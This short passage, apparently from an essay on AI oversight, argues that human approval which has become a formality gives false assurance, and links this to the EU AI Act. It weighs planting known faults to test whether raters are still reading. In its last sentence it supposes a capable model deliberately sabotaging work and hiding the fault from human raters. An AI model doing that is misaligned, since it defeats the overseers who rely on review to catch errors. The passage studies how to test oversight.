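Human approval that has become a formality can be worse than none, because managers and regulators may believe that someone has checked. Jain and colleagues connect this to the European Union's AI Act, which calls for effective human oversight. They think oversight can't be effective unless people and AI together judge better than the AI alone.

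Secretly mixing in outputs with known faults would expose raters who have stopped reading. It would show less about whether raters can catch deliberate sabotage, because a fault the company planted may be much easier to spot than one a capable model is trying to hide.
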